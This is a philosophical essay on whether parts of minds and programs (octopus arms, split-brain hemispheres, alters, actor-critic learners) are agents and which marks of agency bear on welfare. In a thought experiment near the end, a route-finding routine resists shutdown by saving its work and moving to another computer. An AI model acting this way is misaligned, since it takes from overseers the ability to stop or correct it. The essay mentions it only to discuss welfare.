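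Experiments on intact octopuses show where the learning takes place. *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues, 2020) describes training octopuses to put one arm into an opaque, Y-shaped maze. According to *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, both branches held food, but a net blocked the food in one. Five of six octopuses learned which way to reach. In a second maze, with one rough branch and one smooth, five of another six learned which texture led to the food, whichever side it was on.

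The octopuses could then solve the mazes with arms they had not used before. If an arm had learned the task by itself, the learning could not have transferred to other arms so easily, so the brain must have learned it. Gutnick describes the animal as having "one brain and eight very clever arms". As with the rat's dorsomedial striatum, the whole animal is flexible and the part supplies something the animal needs.

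An arm also avoids grabbing its owner, but it doesn't need a self-model, or any other representation, to do this. *Self-recognition mechanism between skin and suckers* (2014) found that a chemical in octopus skin stops the suckers from attaching. Octopuses do seem to recognise their own severed arms, since they treat them as food less often than other octopuses' arms, but that is an ability of the whole octopus. Carls-Diamante cites a proposal that each arm may form a map of itself from the order in which its suckers touch things. If so, each arm would have a simple body model.

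None of these experiments changed what a severed arm's movements led to. The zoologist Adrian Horridge ran a test that did this with headless cockroaches in 1962. One insect got a shock whenever its leg dropped below a certain height. A second got shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg was. When Horridge then gave both insects shocks for lowering the leg, the first kept its leg up more than the second did. Its nerve cord had learned what difference the leg's position made. An octopus arm has far more neurons than a cockroach's nerve cord and might well pass such a test, so the arm's verdict for flexibility is "unknown" rather than "no".

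### Half a brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1960s Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing patients who had had this operation. They flashed a picture for about a tenth of a second to one side of where the patient was looking, so that it reached only the opposite hemisphere.

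Split-brain patients could name a picture shown on the right, because it reached the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people. When the picture was on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing. Yet the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could find the matching object by touch.

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux later studied a teenager known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could spell. When they asked what job he wanted, P.S. said draughtsman. When they put the question only to his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" in letter tiles. This is the most direct evidence that the two hemispheres can have different goals, but it is one answer from one boy, and teenagers often have more than one ambition.

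Another of Gazzaniga's experiments bears on flexibility. A red or green light flashed on the left, and the patient had to name the colour. After a wrong guess, the patient would frown, shake his head and then give the right answer. The right hemisphere had seen the light and could hear the mistake. It couldn't speak, but it could move the face, and the left hemisphere could feel the frown. If the right hemisphere frowned to correct the answer, it had found another means to its goal. But the frown might have been an automatic reaction that the left hemisphere learned to use. Even so, right hemispheres solve enough other problems with the left hand that "yes" is a fair verdict on flexibility.

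The right hemisphere also shows a kind of self-recognition. In 1979 Sperry, Eran Zaidel and Dahlia Zaidel showed photographs to the right hemispheres of two patients, who picked out pictures of themselves and reacted with suitable emotion. But the photographs were of the whole person, so the hemisphere's self-model was a model of that person rather than of the hemisphere.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the usual account by testing two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. As expected, the patients could not compare shapes on opposite sides of their vision. But they could tell when a shape appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at reporting where and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even when they were confident of having seen the shape. Pinto and colleagues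 concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side and can pick up cues from what the other does, so two systems could give the impression of one. Two patients are too few to settle the matter, but if Pinto and colleagues are right, neither hemisphere has sole control of a hand or of speech, which makes it harder to say where one supposed agent ends and the other begins. The hemispheres also share a brainstem and a body.

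Some people live with only one hemisphere. Ahsan Moosa and colleagues followed up 115 children after surgeons removed or disconnected one hemisphere to stop seizures. An average of about six years after surgery, 83% could walk independently and 70% had satisfactory spoken language, but only 42% could read satisfactorily. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. Each remaining hemisphere contained the same broad networks as a typical brain, with stronger connections between them.

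One hemisphere is therefore enough for a person with plans and a sense of self. It doesn't follow that everyone with an intact brain is two persons, as the philosopher Roland Puccetti inferred in 1973. Cutting a bar magnet in half makes two magnets, each with a north and a south pole, but there was only one magnet before the cut. Children's brains also reorganise after the operation, so the surviving hemisphere may do things it would never have done alongside the other.

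In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter takes a middle position. On her view, a split-brain patient comprises two thinkers but is one person. Each thinker has its own beliefs and intentions and acts on them. But neither is a person in its own right, because a person has to be self-conscious and neither thinker distinguishes itself from the other. When either thinker thinks "I", the word refers to the whole patient. If she is right, the two thinkers are examples of what Roelofs thought possible, agents inside us that never think of themselves as parts.

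In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Gottlieb sets out Schechter's argument that the two thinkers also have separate experiences. Each hemisphere can support conscious experience, but the patient can't report or use both hemispheres' experiences together. Schechter infers that nobody has both together, so they belong to two subjects. Gottlieb finds this inference highly contentious, because people may experience more than they can report. In an experiment by George Sperling, people who glimpsed 12 letters felt that they had seen them all but could name only about four.

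Gottlieb estimates the probability that a split-brain patient or an octopus contains more than one subject that can feel good or bad, assuming that an animal is one subject unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. For split-brain patients, the estimate is up to 0.1. For an octopus containing nine subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm, it is at most 0.025 in normal circumstances and 0.035 in rare ones, such as after amputation. Because these estimates concern feeling and not agency, one could accept all three and still think that a split-brain hemisphere is probably an agent.

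### Alters

People with dissociative identity disorder have two or more distinct identities, called alters, and gaps in their memory. An alter may have its own name, age and opinions, and may say it knows nothing about what another did yesterday. It thinks of itself as separate from the others, but neither hemisphere of a split-brain patient seems to think of itself that way.

Memory tests suggest that alters are less separate than they believe. In a 2012 study, Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues asked eleven patients for personal details, such as a best friend's name, while one alter was in control. Later, another alter that claimed not to know these details had to sort words quickly by pressing one of two keys. Words that matched the first alter's details slowed the responses, which suggests that the patients recognised them. The patients may still have been sincere in claiming not to know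 the details, since people can fail to recall something that influences their behaviour.

Alters don't seem to be mere acting either. Simone Reinders and colleagues scanned eleven patients in 2012 while they listened to descriptions of their own traumatic memories. Blood flow in the brain, heart rate and other measures differed between an identity that regarded the memories as its own and one that did not. Eighteen healthy people who had practised playing two such identities did not reproduce the pattern. But strong moods also change brain activity and heart rate, so a physical difference between two states isn't enough to show that there are two agents.

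While an alter is in control, it can use nearly everything the person can, so it easily passes tests of flexibility. It is harder to tell whether the alter itself is passing them, because two agents taking turns could behave much like one person in two very different moods. It would help to know whether an alter pursues its goals while another is in control. Some patients report that an alter interferes by moving a hand or putting a thought into their head. If researchers could show that the interfering alter changes its method when the other blocks it, there would be a good case for two agents at the same time.

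### Which marks go together

In the table, goals and flexibility tend to rise and fall together, partly because we used flexibility as evidence of goals. Self-maintenance follows a different pattern. The gut's neurons and the octopus arm maintain their own tissue for as long as they have supplies but show no clear goals, while the critic has something like a goal but does nothing to maintain itself.

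A part's ability to work alone is a poor guide to whether it is an agent. A programmer could copy the critic into another program to rate a different actor's moves, and a piece of colon works in a dish. An alter can't leave its patient, but it is a much better candidate for agency than the colon. Clear self-models appear only in the parts that can use much of a human brain, as one would expect if self-models require a lot of machinery.

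An agent must by definition have goals. It also needs a boundary, but the boundary can be leaky, as it is for the hemispheres. Flexibility is the best evidence of goals, though an agent with only one available action can't show flexibility. The critic has no self-model and doesn't maintain itself, so anyone who counts it as an agent must deny that agency requires either.

No single mark is enough to make a part an agent, unless having its own goal already counts as acting for that goal. A relay has a boundary, a speakerphone corrects for its own output, and a brick survives removal from a wall, yet none of them is an agent. Goals and flexibility together come closest to being enough, but whether they are depends largely on how strictly a goal is defined, since the critic's goal amounts to reducing an error.

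### Goals in one part, planning in another

A system can be an agent even if none of its parts is. A delivery robot, for example, might have four components: a text file containing an address, a map of which streets are open, a planner that finds the quickest route between any two points on the map, and a motor controller that follows whatever route it receives. A short program passes information between them. If a street closes, the map changes, the planner returns a new route, and the robot follows it.

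The robot has a goal and finds new means to it, but no component does both. The file specifies the goal but doesn't act on it. The planner would find a route to the wrong address just as readily, and the controller would drive into a river if the route went there. Similarly, if one region of a brain stores what is valuable and another works out how to get it, we have not found two agents, though we may have found parts of one.

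People also divide agency among themselves. An investor may leave the planning to a financial adviser, who ideally considers only the investor's goals. We worry about advisers who earn commission because their own goals may influence the plans. We can check a planning component for hidden goals by giving it opposite tasks. If a route planner sends people past the same petrol station whether they are heading for the coast or the mountains, it may have a goal nobody gave it, or its designer may have built it to bring the station business.

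A whole can also have a goal that none of its parts has. The actor and critic, for example, pursue reward only together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that, in the one-step case, describing the pair as a single reward-seeking agent is a faithful simplification, meaning that a change to the detailed model has the same results as the corresponding change to the simple one.

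They also measured how well such a simplification works when it isn't exact. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. For comparison, they also predicted that pollution levels would stay the same.

| How each country decides | Error if each country is one agent | Error if nothing changes |
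|---|---|---|
| Citizens state how much they value pollution and pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

With the first two methods, a country behaves very much like a single agent. With a random dictator, treating the country as a single agent gives worse predictions than ignoring the change. The citizens are equally good agents in all three cases, so how much of an agent the country is depends on how it combines their votes.

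Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a supposed larger agent can't respond to changes elsewhere if none of the mechanisms that make it up do. It is then an agent only in a trivial sense. The robot's planner does respond to changes in the map, even though it has no goals.

### Why the marks disagree

The word "agent" may cover several kinds of thing. Biologists who use it are often interested in systems that keep themselves going, AI researchers in systems that pursue goals, and philosophers like Rovane in beings that reason about what to do. If the word does cover several kinds of thing, the differing verdicts on whether the gut is an agent conflict no more than those of a botanist who calls a tomato a fruit and a cook who doesn't.

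This explains why the gut and the critic have almost opposite profiles, and it can also explain why we expect the marks to go together. Animals evolved goals that mostly helped them to survive and reproduce, so in a whole animal self-maintenance and the pursuit of goals usually occur together. A programmer can build a system that pursues goals without maintaining itself, because people supply the computer's electricity and repairs. An animal's body similarly supplies its parts with energy and repairs.

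Alternatively, there may be one kind of agency that comes in degrees. The many "partly" verdicts and the simulated countries support this view. Hasler draws a similar idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith's work on octopuses: integration may be a matter of degree, so an octopus need not contain exactly one subject or exactly nine. Degrees are easy to compare within a single mark. For example, we can say that a split-brain patient's hemispheres are more separate than an alter's memories, or that the habit system is less flexible than a planner.

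Comparisons work less well across marks. The critic shows more flexibility than the gut but less self-maintenance, so ranking them on a single scale requires us to decide how much weight each mark gets, and the evidence gives us no basis for doing that.

A third possibility is that the verdicts depend on how we choose to describe the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions and argue that checking any of them requires a choice that the system doesn't make for us:

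- *Where the boundary is.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.
- *Whether the system is the source of its actions.* The method for discovering agents answers this differently depending on which variables we include.
- *What counts as a goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal. To rule this out, we need some further principle, such as a preference for goals that are useful in explaining what the system does.
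- *What counts as adapting.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that nothing is an agent except relative to one.

The dependence of agency on a frame of reference explains several puzzles, such as why one description of the actor and critic contains two agents and another contains one. Whether something is an agent is still a matter of fact once the frame is chosen, just as anyone can check that a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the platform. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames predict much more than others. They suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames, but leave the question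 open.

Differences in frame also can't explain most of the disagreement in the table. We fixed each part's boundary before judging it, and we can also fix what counts as a goal or as adapting. The reversed piece of intestine will still push food the wrong way and still be living tissue that repairs itself. The marks therefore disagree even within a single frame, and the idea that there are several kinds of agency best explains this. The idea that agency comes in degrees explains why so many of the verdicts are "partly".

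The choice of frame matters most for borderline cases like the critic, which counts as adapting only if the boundary includes its learning rule. The employee is an agent in any frame that an employer, a doctor or a friend would have reason to use.

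## Which marks matter for welfare

When a firm loses its largest customer, the employees who lose their jobs are harmed. It is much less clear whether the firm is also harmed, beyond the harm to its people. Two people could agree about the firm's goals and how flexibly it pursues them, yet disagree about whether the loss harms it because they hold different theories of welfare. The same can happen with a part of a brain or a program.

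### What each theory looks for

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and badly to the extent that it contains pain, in a broad sense that includes nausea and itching. Some hedonists think pleasure is a distinctive feeling, or a dimension of experience like the loudness of a sound. A part could presumably have such a feeling without wanting or doing anything. Other hedonists think an experience is pleasant because the subject wants to have it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain that this view is appealing because a hot bath, chocolate cake and a hard crossword can all be pleasant but don't feel alike. On this view, two of the marks matter, because a part can feel pleasure only if it has a desire and that desire is about its own experience.

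Desire satisfaction theories hold that the more people get what they want, the better their lives go, with or without pleasure. Fred Feldman imagines a man who wants only peace and quiet, gets them, and dies happy without any sensory pleasure. On these theories, the central mark is that the part has its own goal, and choosing means flexibly matters as evidence of that goal. But most defenders don't count every desire. Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw was off, and it is hard to see how turning on another radio would do him any good. Chris Heathwood concludes that welfare depends on what genuinely attracts us, not on everything we are disposed to bring about. The critic in an actor-critic system is disposed to reduce its errors, which seems a lot like Quinn's disposition to turn on radios.

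According to objective list theories, several things are good for a subject, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Achievement requires goals and usually some flexibility, and friendship seems to require a fairly rich model of oneself and others. On one version, perfectionism, a good life for anything consists of developing the capacities that make it the kind of thing it is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play Minecraft. When Voyager works out how to make a new item, it stores the instructions and can use them to make items that are harder to produce. They think such a system could come to have significant welfare if perfectionism is true.

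Some philosophers think that anything with natural functions has a good of its own. Brady (2025), in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, discusses Stan van Hooft's related view that a being suffers when it fails to realise the ends its nature sets, whether or not it is aware of them. If every natural function gave its bearer a good, a blocked kidney would be badly off, as well as its owner. Also requiring the thing to maintain itself would exclude the kidney but include each of its cells.

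| Theory | What is good for a subject | Marks that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, with pleasure as a feeling | Pleasant feelings | None directly |
| Hedonism, with pleasure as a wanted experience | Experiences it wants to have | Goals and a simple self-model |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what it wants | Goals, with flexibility as evidence |
| Objective list | Knowledge, achievement, friendship and so on | Goals and flexibility, and a self-model for some goods |
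| Natural functions | Doing what its nature equips it to do | Self-maintenance and natural function |

All five views also need a boundary, to settle which states belong to the part.

These theories can imply very different things about the same part. The reversed piece of intestine, for example, fails at its natural function, so on the last view things go badly for it even though the patient is better off. On a desire theory, the operation doesn't harm the piece, because it has no goals to frustrate. On a hedonist theory, the answer depends on whether the piece feels anything.

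### Does a welfare subject have to be conscious?

Many philosophers hold that only a phenomenally conscious being can be a welfare subject, whatever the welfare goods turn out to be. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject this experience requirement. They start from a principle they call Simple Connection, that something is a welfare subject if and only if it can possess at least one welfare good. On the most widely accepted accounts of desire and knowledge, a system can have both without being conscious. So if satisfied desires or knowledge are welfare goods, an unconscious system can be a welfare subject.

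Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), replies that this would attribute welfare to far too many things. Health is plausibly a welfare good, and a plant can be healthy, but we don't usually think that plants have welfare. Being loved is also plausibly good for those who can benefit from it, and someone may love an orchid. Veit thinks such things count as goods only when they belong to a conscious subject. This seems coherent, just as a ball in the net counts as a goal only during a match, but it doesn't explain why the subject must be conscious.

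Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to show that consciousness can't play this role. They imagine a zombie, a being that acts just like a human but has no experience. Suppose we give it a single, unchanging experience of a plain white visual field. If satisfying its desires didn't benefit the zombie before, it presumably still doesn't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the same is true if the experience we add is a constant mild pleasure. Veit agrees about the white field but says the pleasure would make the zombie a welfare subject. In Veit's view, satisfying the zombie's desires still wouldn't benefit it, because the pleasure has nothing to do with them, but it would if the zombie felt motivated by its desires and felt satisfied when it fulfilled them.

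That may be right, but Veit's version of the case adds good feelings, which a hedonist would already count as valuable. It therefore can't show that consciousness makes the satisfaction of desires valuable in itself.

People also seem to gain or lose welfare while unconscious, for example when someone's book wins a prize while she is asleep. Andrew Lee therefore argues that a welfare subject need only be *capable* of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being could then be a welfare subject without ever having an experience. Veit accepts this implication. If scientists copied a human being, kept the copy frozen for five years and then destroyed it, Veit would call the copy a welfare subject whose welfare was zero.

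The word "capable" causes more trouble when we apply it to parts. People can live with only one hemisphere, so each half of an ordinary brain may be capable of supporting consciousness on its own. If that capacity were enough, each of us would contain two extra welfare subjects. A defender of the requirement should probably say that a part must be capable of having its own experiences while it is still part of the whole.

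### Consciousness without emotion, and emotion without consciousness

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses trolley problems to test which features matter. If a trolley must hit either one conscious human or five zombies, Chalmers would save the human. Chalmers is less sure about choosing between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, but in practice would save the zombies in case they matter.

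Chalmers then considers Vulcans, conscious beings that never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. They still have projects, such as advancing science, which they pursue because they judge them important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. On this view, consciousness is probably necessary for mattering morally, but valence is not.

Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He thinks only desires that involve affect, meaning emotions and similar states, count towards welfare. For example, someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what she is most disposed to do, but gives up something she would have liked. This restriction also explains why a corporation can have aims without having welfare. A Vulcan with no affect would not benefit from having its desires satisfied,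 although Mogensen allows that we might owe it respect.

However, affect may not have to be conscious. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces that they didn't consciously see, then gave them a drink. The faces made no difference to how people said they felt, but did affect how much thirsty people poured and drank. Sceptics reply that the faces may have caused conscious feelings too slight or brief to notice.

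For stronger emotions, Mogensen turns to an imaginary case by Shelly Kagan. A scientist captures a small robot on a distant planet and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs for its life. We know that the robots are not conscious, yet cutting it open still seems wrong. Kagan thinks this is because the robots are agents, but Mogensen thinks it is because they have emotions, since breaking up a corporation doesn't shock us in the same way. But it is very hard to picture a desperate mother without imagining that she feels something, as Mogensen concedes, so this intuition is weak evidence about unconscious beings.

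If affect is what matters, we can at least look for signs of it in a part. Experimenters repeatedly passed a predator-like shadow over fruit flies. The flies moved and hopped more the more often it passed, and took tens of seconds to calm down after it was gone. The shadow also influenced whether starved flies stayed near food. We could check whether a part's reaction to a bad result similarly grows with repetition, outlasts its cause and affects unrelated choices. The critic's correction of its scores does not obviously do this. Many theories also hold that emotions involve sensing the state of one's body. A gut would meet this standard better than a program, although Mogensen worries that it may be too closely modelled on animals.

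### Unfelt harm

In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, Carruthers (2004) asks whether something can harm a creature's mental life without being phenomenally conscious. He sets aside cases like that of a man who never finds out that his wife is deceiving him. The man may be worse off, but the deception hasn't affected his mental life. Carruthers had argued in *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999) that the most basic mental harm is a thwarted desire. An animal that wants to drink and believes it isn't drinking has a desire and a belief that conflict, whether or not there is something it is like to have them.

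The 2004 paper extends this to pain and grief. Carruthers compares pain with colour. A monkey may pick a fruit because it sees that the fruit is red and has learned that red fruit is ripe. Its perception of red can guide the choice without being phenomenally conscious. Some creatures react to a colour without any such learning. For example, the sight of red enrages male sticklebacks in the breeding season. Similarly, an animal might perceive damage in its paw, find it repellent and try to get rid of it without phenomenal consciousness.

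This possibility matters in practice mainly because Carruthers thinks a mental state is phenomenally conscious only if the creature can have thoughts about that state, which perhaps even chimpanzees can't do. If consciousness requires less, these animals may be conscious, and we don't need a theory of unfelt suffering to explain why we should sympathise with them.

Carruthers's account of thwarted desire is a useful test for parts because it requires the creature to register that it has not got what it wants. An output neuron that promotes an action may never receive a signal about which action the system selected. In that case, even if the neuron wanted its action to be selected, failure would have no effect on its mental life. A neuron that receives and uses such a signal is a better candidate for this kind of harm.

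Brady argues that suffering, at least, has to be felt, since people suffer when they have an unpleasant experience and want it to stop. Jennifer Corns holds that suffering is significant disruption to agency. On this view, a runner whose injury ends her running suffers even if she doesn't currently care about running, and a part could suffer without feeling anything. Brady objects that some suffering improves our agency. Pain gets us to protect a wound more reliably than seeing it would, and remorse gets us to apologise. Neither would count as suffering on Corns's view, but both plainly do.

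Corns can reply that pain may disrupt one activity while helping with another. Brady thinks this reply changes which kind of agency is under discussion. But a toothache can stop someone from working and also send her to the dentist, and there is no contradiction in calling it suffering because of the first effect. Brady's argument is therefore less decisive than he claims. It also concerns only suffering, so it leaves open whether the man whose wife deceives him is worse off.

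In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) argues against the philosopher Leonard Dung for the more radical view that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance. One reason is that if consciousness is a physical process in our brains, other creatures will have processes that resemble it only in some ways. There may be no fact about whether these are similar enough to count as conscious, and a creature's moral status should not depend on how we choose to use a word. The other reason is that we seem to learn that pain is bad by attending to our own pain, but many materialists think that consciousness is very different from how it seems when we attend to it. If they are right, we have less reason to trust our impression of its value.

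Kammerer suggests that ethics could rely on desires instead of consciousness, because we can define desires by what they do. But desire has borderline cases too, such as the critic's. These cases don't refute the proposal, since Kammerer accepts that desires come in many kinds and degrees, but we would still have to decide which states to call desires.

The debate relies heavily on intuitions about zombies, Vulcans and unconscious robots, which are poor evidence because nobody has encountered such beings. It seems reasonable to take unfelt welfare seriously without being confident that it exists. The case for welfare is even weaker for a simple part like the critic, because it depends on the disputed assumptions that unconscious beings can have welfare and that a bare disposition is the kind of desire that matters.

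### Agency as a separate route

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, ask which AI systems might be moral patients, meaning beings that matter morally for their own sake. They treat consciousness as one possible basis for this and "robust agency" as another. They describe three levels of robust agency:

- An *intentional* agent sets and pursues goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
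- A *reflective* agent can also endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A *rational* agent can also judge whether these are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

Each level adds a reason why agency might matter. An intentional agent has desires, and satisfying them may make its life go better. A reflective agent can care about what kind of agent it is and how others treat it. A rational agent can make agreements with others, and Kantian philosophers think rational agents deserve respect. Long, Sebo and colleagues accept that agency is a more controversial basis for moral concern than consciousness, since many philosophers think only conscious beings can be moral patients. But they think it would be rash to dismiss the idea while companies are building increasingly complex agents.

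The levels fit the marks fairly well. Intentional agency corresponds to having goals and flexible means of pursuing them, and reflective agency requires a model of oneself as having goals. A split-brain hemisphere may be an intentional agent, but it is less clear whether it can reflect on its desires separately from the other hemisphere. Rational agency is close to what Rovane requires of any agent. Of the parts discussed so far that are not whole human beings, only an alter might have it.

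Since then, Veit has argued that an AI system will be a welfare subject only if it becomes sentient. Other critics doubt that language agents, programs built around a language model, have real beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think they do, but propose a condition that would exclude corporations and characters in novels. A marionette may move as though it wanted things, but the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that very movement. Similarly, they think that when a lawyer files a lawsuit on behalf of Microsoft, the explanation depends on the lawyer's thoughts about filing it.

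This condition is useful for judging parts of a mind. An identity is a marionette if someone deliberately acts it out and decides what "it" will say next, but not if it is an alter that speaks without anyone else planning its words. The condition seems too strict for corporations, though, since a large firm may do something that no employee had in mind, such as gradually abandoning a town as each manager cuts costs.

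We might owe an agent respect even if it has no welfare of its own. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes the morality of humanity, which concerns how well others' lives go, from the morality of respect, which recognises rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even unwisely. Many animals fall only under the first, and Mogensen asks whether some beings could fall only under the second. Suppose an alter gives coherent reasons for refusing a therapy that would merge it with the patient's other alters. If the alter is a rational agent, we might owe its refusal some respect even if it has no welfare apart from the patient's.

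Most inner conflicts do not involve a part that offers reasons or principles. Reducing Suffering quotes a woman who had worked out that a painful cervical smear test every few years was worth it because it could detect cancer early. Part of her remained unconvinced, and she screamed during the test. Her fear came with no reasons or principles, so respect for rational agency would not protect it, but the pain still mattered because the woman herself felt it.

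### Whose suffering is it?

Metzinger thinks an unpleasant state is suffering only if its subject experiences it as its own. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, proposes four conditions that a system has to meet in order to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious self-model.
3. This self-model includes a state with negative valence, such as a representation of a thwarted preference.
4. The state is *transparent*, meaning that the system can't experience it as a mere representation.

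Transparency is the least familiar of these conditions. Someone watching a horror film can remind herself that the monster is only a picture, but she can't distance herself from the pain of a burned hand, even if she believes her brain constructs it, because the pain seems to be part of her. Metzinger thinks being forced to identify with a bad state in this way is the essence of suffering. Any robot with a conscious, transparent body model would similarly identify with the damage the model represented. Metzinger offers the four conditions as necessary but does not claim they are jointly sufficient.

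Feeling bad may not require a self-model. A patient might wake from an anaesthetic with a terrible headache and, for a few seconds, no idea who or where she is. The headache is surely already bad for her. Metzinger can agree, because the sense of ownership does not require concepts or beliefs. A very rudimentary self-model would be enough for that sense, and many simple animals might have one.

A small network in the gut would be a harder case if it had one unpleasant experience and no representation of itself. By Metzinger's standard it would not suffer. But if the experience is unpleasant, it is hard to see why the network would have to represent it as its own for it to be bad. A child can own a house she doesn't know she inherited, and an experience might likewise belong to a part that doesn't represent it as belonging to anyone. Metzinger could answer that an experience nobody owns is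 not unpleasant *to* anyone. Brady requires only an unpleasant experience and a desire for it to stop, and some hedonists would not require the desire.

The lack of a self-model is a reason to deny that a part suffers in Metzinger's sense, but not a good reason to conclude that it can't feel bad. A part without a self-model still can't suffer in ways that require representing itself, such as feeling ashamed of itself or dreading its own end.

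A self-model also helps to show who is suffering. The main self-model in a human brain represents the whole person. When a brain network adds a bad state to that model, the person suffers, and we have no reason to think that the network suffers too. On Metzinger's account, the network would need its own conscious self-model to suffer separately.

A whole and its parts can differ in welfare if both are subjects. Reducing Suffering describes a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate the neurons of a brain by phoning one another. If the system were conscious, it might be happy and relaxed while the citizens were exhausted. Each citizen has a self-model, but none of these models represents the whole system.

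### Is a route finder content or frustrated?

Even if a part has experiences, we may be unable to tell whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. For example, suppose a routine uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, to find the shortest route from town A to town D. The roads run from A to B (1 km), B to C (2 km), C to D (1 km), A to C (4 km) and B to D (5 km).

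1. The routine starts at A and records that B is 1 km away and C is 4 km away.
2. It goes to B, the nearest town it hasn't examined. By way of B, C is only 3 km from A, and D is 6 km.
3. It goes to C and finds that D is only 4 km from A by this route.
4. It goes to D and stops, having found that the shortest path is A–B–C–D.

We could attribute any of three moods to the routine, and each would fit the same steps. We could call it content, because it makes progress at every step, or frustrated until step 4, when it finds what it was looking for. We could also call it restless, as if each town bothered it until it had looked there.

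Suppose a programmer gives the routine a self-model that records its progress and predicts how long the rest will take. The programmer also lets it resist shutdown. If another process tries to end it, it saves its work and moves to a different computer, and if that fails, it looks for another way to continue. The routine is now a much better candidate for an agent, but we still can't tell whether it is content, because either enjoyment or distress can make someone resist stopping. A girl may refuse to come to dinner because she is enjoying a game, and her father may refuse because he can't bear to stop looking for his keys.

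Metzinger describes a similar gap in people. We have what Metzinger calls an existence bias, a tendency to do almost anything to prolong our lives. In a small pilot study, philosophy students received ten signals a day at random times for a week and decided whether they would want to relive the moment just before each signal. On average, they would have relived almost 31% of the moments. Metzinger warns that the sample was neither large nor representative, and many of the rejected moments may have been neutral. Even so, a person can want to go on living without finding most moments worth repeating.

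The sign of a reward in reinforcement learning doesn't settle questions about welfare, because adding the same constant to every reward can leave a learner's behaviour unchanged. Suppose one lever gives 3 points and another gives 1, and a model-free learner moves its score for a lever a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. Subtracting 5 from both rewards and from the learner's starting scores makes both rewards negative, but a learner whose choices depend only on the difference between its scores will behave as before.

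If we subtract 10 from every reward, the levers give −7 and −9. If we also lower the starting scores by 10, each score stays exactly 10 points below what it would have been. For example, with α = 0.1, a score of 2 and a reward of 3 give a new score of 2.1, while a score of −8 and a reward of −7 give −7.9. A learner that always picks the higher score, or chooses according to the difference between the scores, will pull the same levers in the same order, even though it now receives only punishments instead of only rewards.

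In this example, the reward is 1 point higher than the old score in both versions. If a learner's pleasure depended on doing better than expected, the two versions would feel the same. If it depended on the reward itself, the learner might enjoy every pull in one version and hate every pull in the other. We can't choose between these theories by watching which levers the learner pulls.

The constant can matter if the learner can end the task. A learner that loses a point for every step in a maze will hurry to the exit, while one that gains a point for every step may wander forever. The learner's behaviour then shows whether it prefers continuing to stopping. But that preference also depends on what happens at the exit. A learner that would lose 1,000 points by leaving may stay in the maze even if it loses points with every step.

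### What each mark contributes

Of the five marks, a goal of the part's own is the best evidence of welfare. On desire satisfaction theories, having such a goal is most of what welfare requires, provided that the part cares about it in the right way. For a hedonist it is weaker evidence, because a program may pursue goals without feeling anything, even though the animals we know best tend to want what they enjoy. Flexible choice of means matters for welfare mainly because it shows that the part has a goal. Once we are sure that the part wants something, further flexibility is better evidence of its ability than of how much is at stake for it.

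We need a boundary to say which experiences or desires belong to the same subject, but a boundary doesn't make anything good or bad for a part. Separability can support the view that two parts could be different subjects, but it doesn't show that they already are. Self-maintenance is direct evidence of welfare only if having natural functions is enough to make things good or bad for a part. Otherwise, it mainly helps us identify a lasting thing that might be a subject.

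A self-model can be evidence of suffering and can help identify who suffers. If a part had a conscious model of itself that included bad states, this would be strong evidence that the part suffers. If the model instead represents the whole person, it suggests that the person is the one who suffers. An unconscious self-model, like the route finder's record of its progress, makes the part a more capable agent but is little evidence that it feels anything.

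None of the marks directly shows whether something has valence, meaning good or bad feelings. A Vulcan could have all five marks without ever having such feelings, and a patch of tissue whose only mark is a boundary could, in principle, be in pain.

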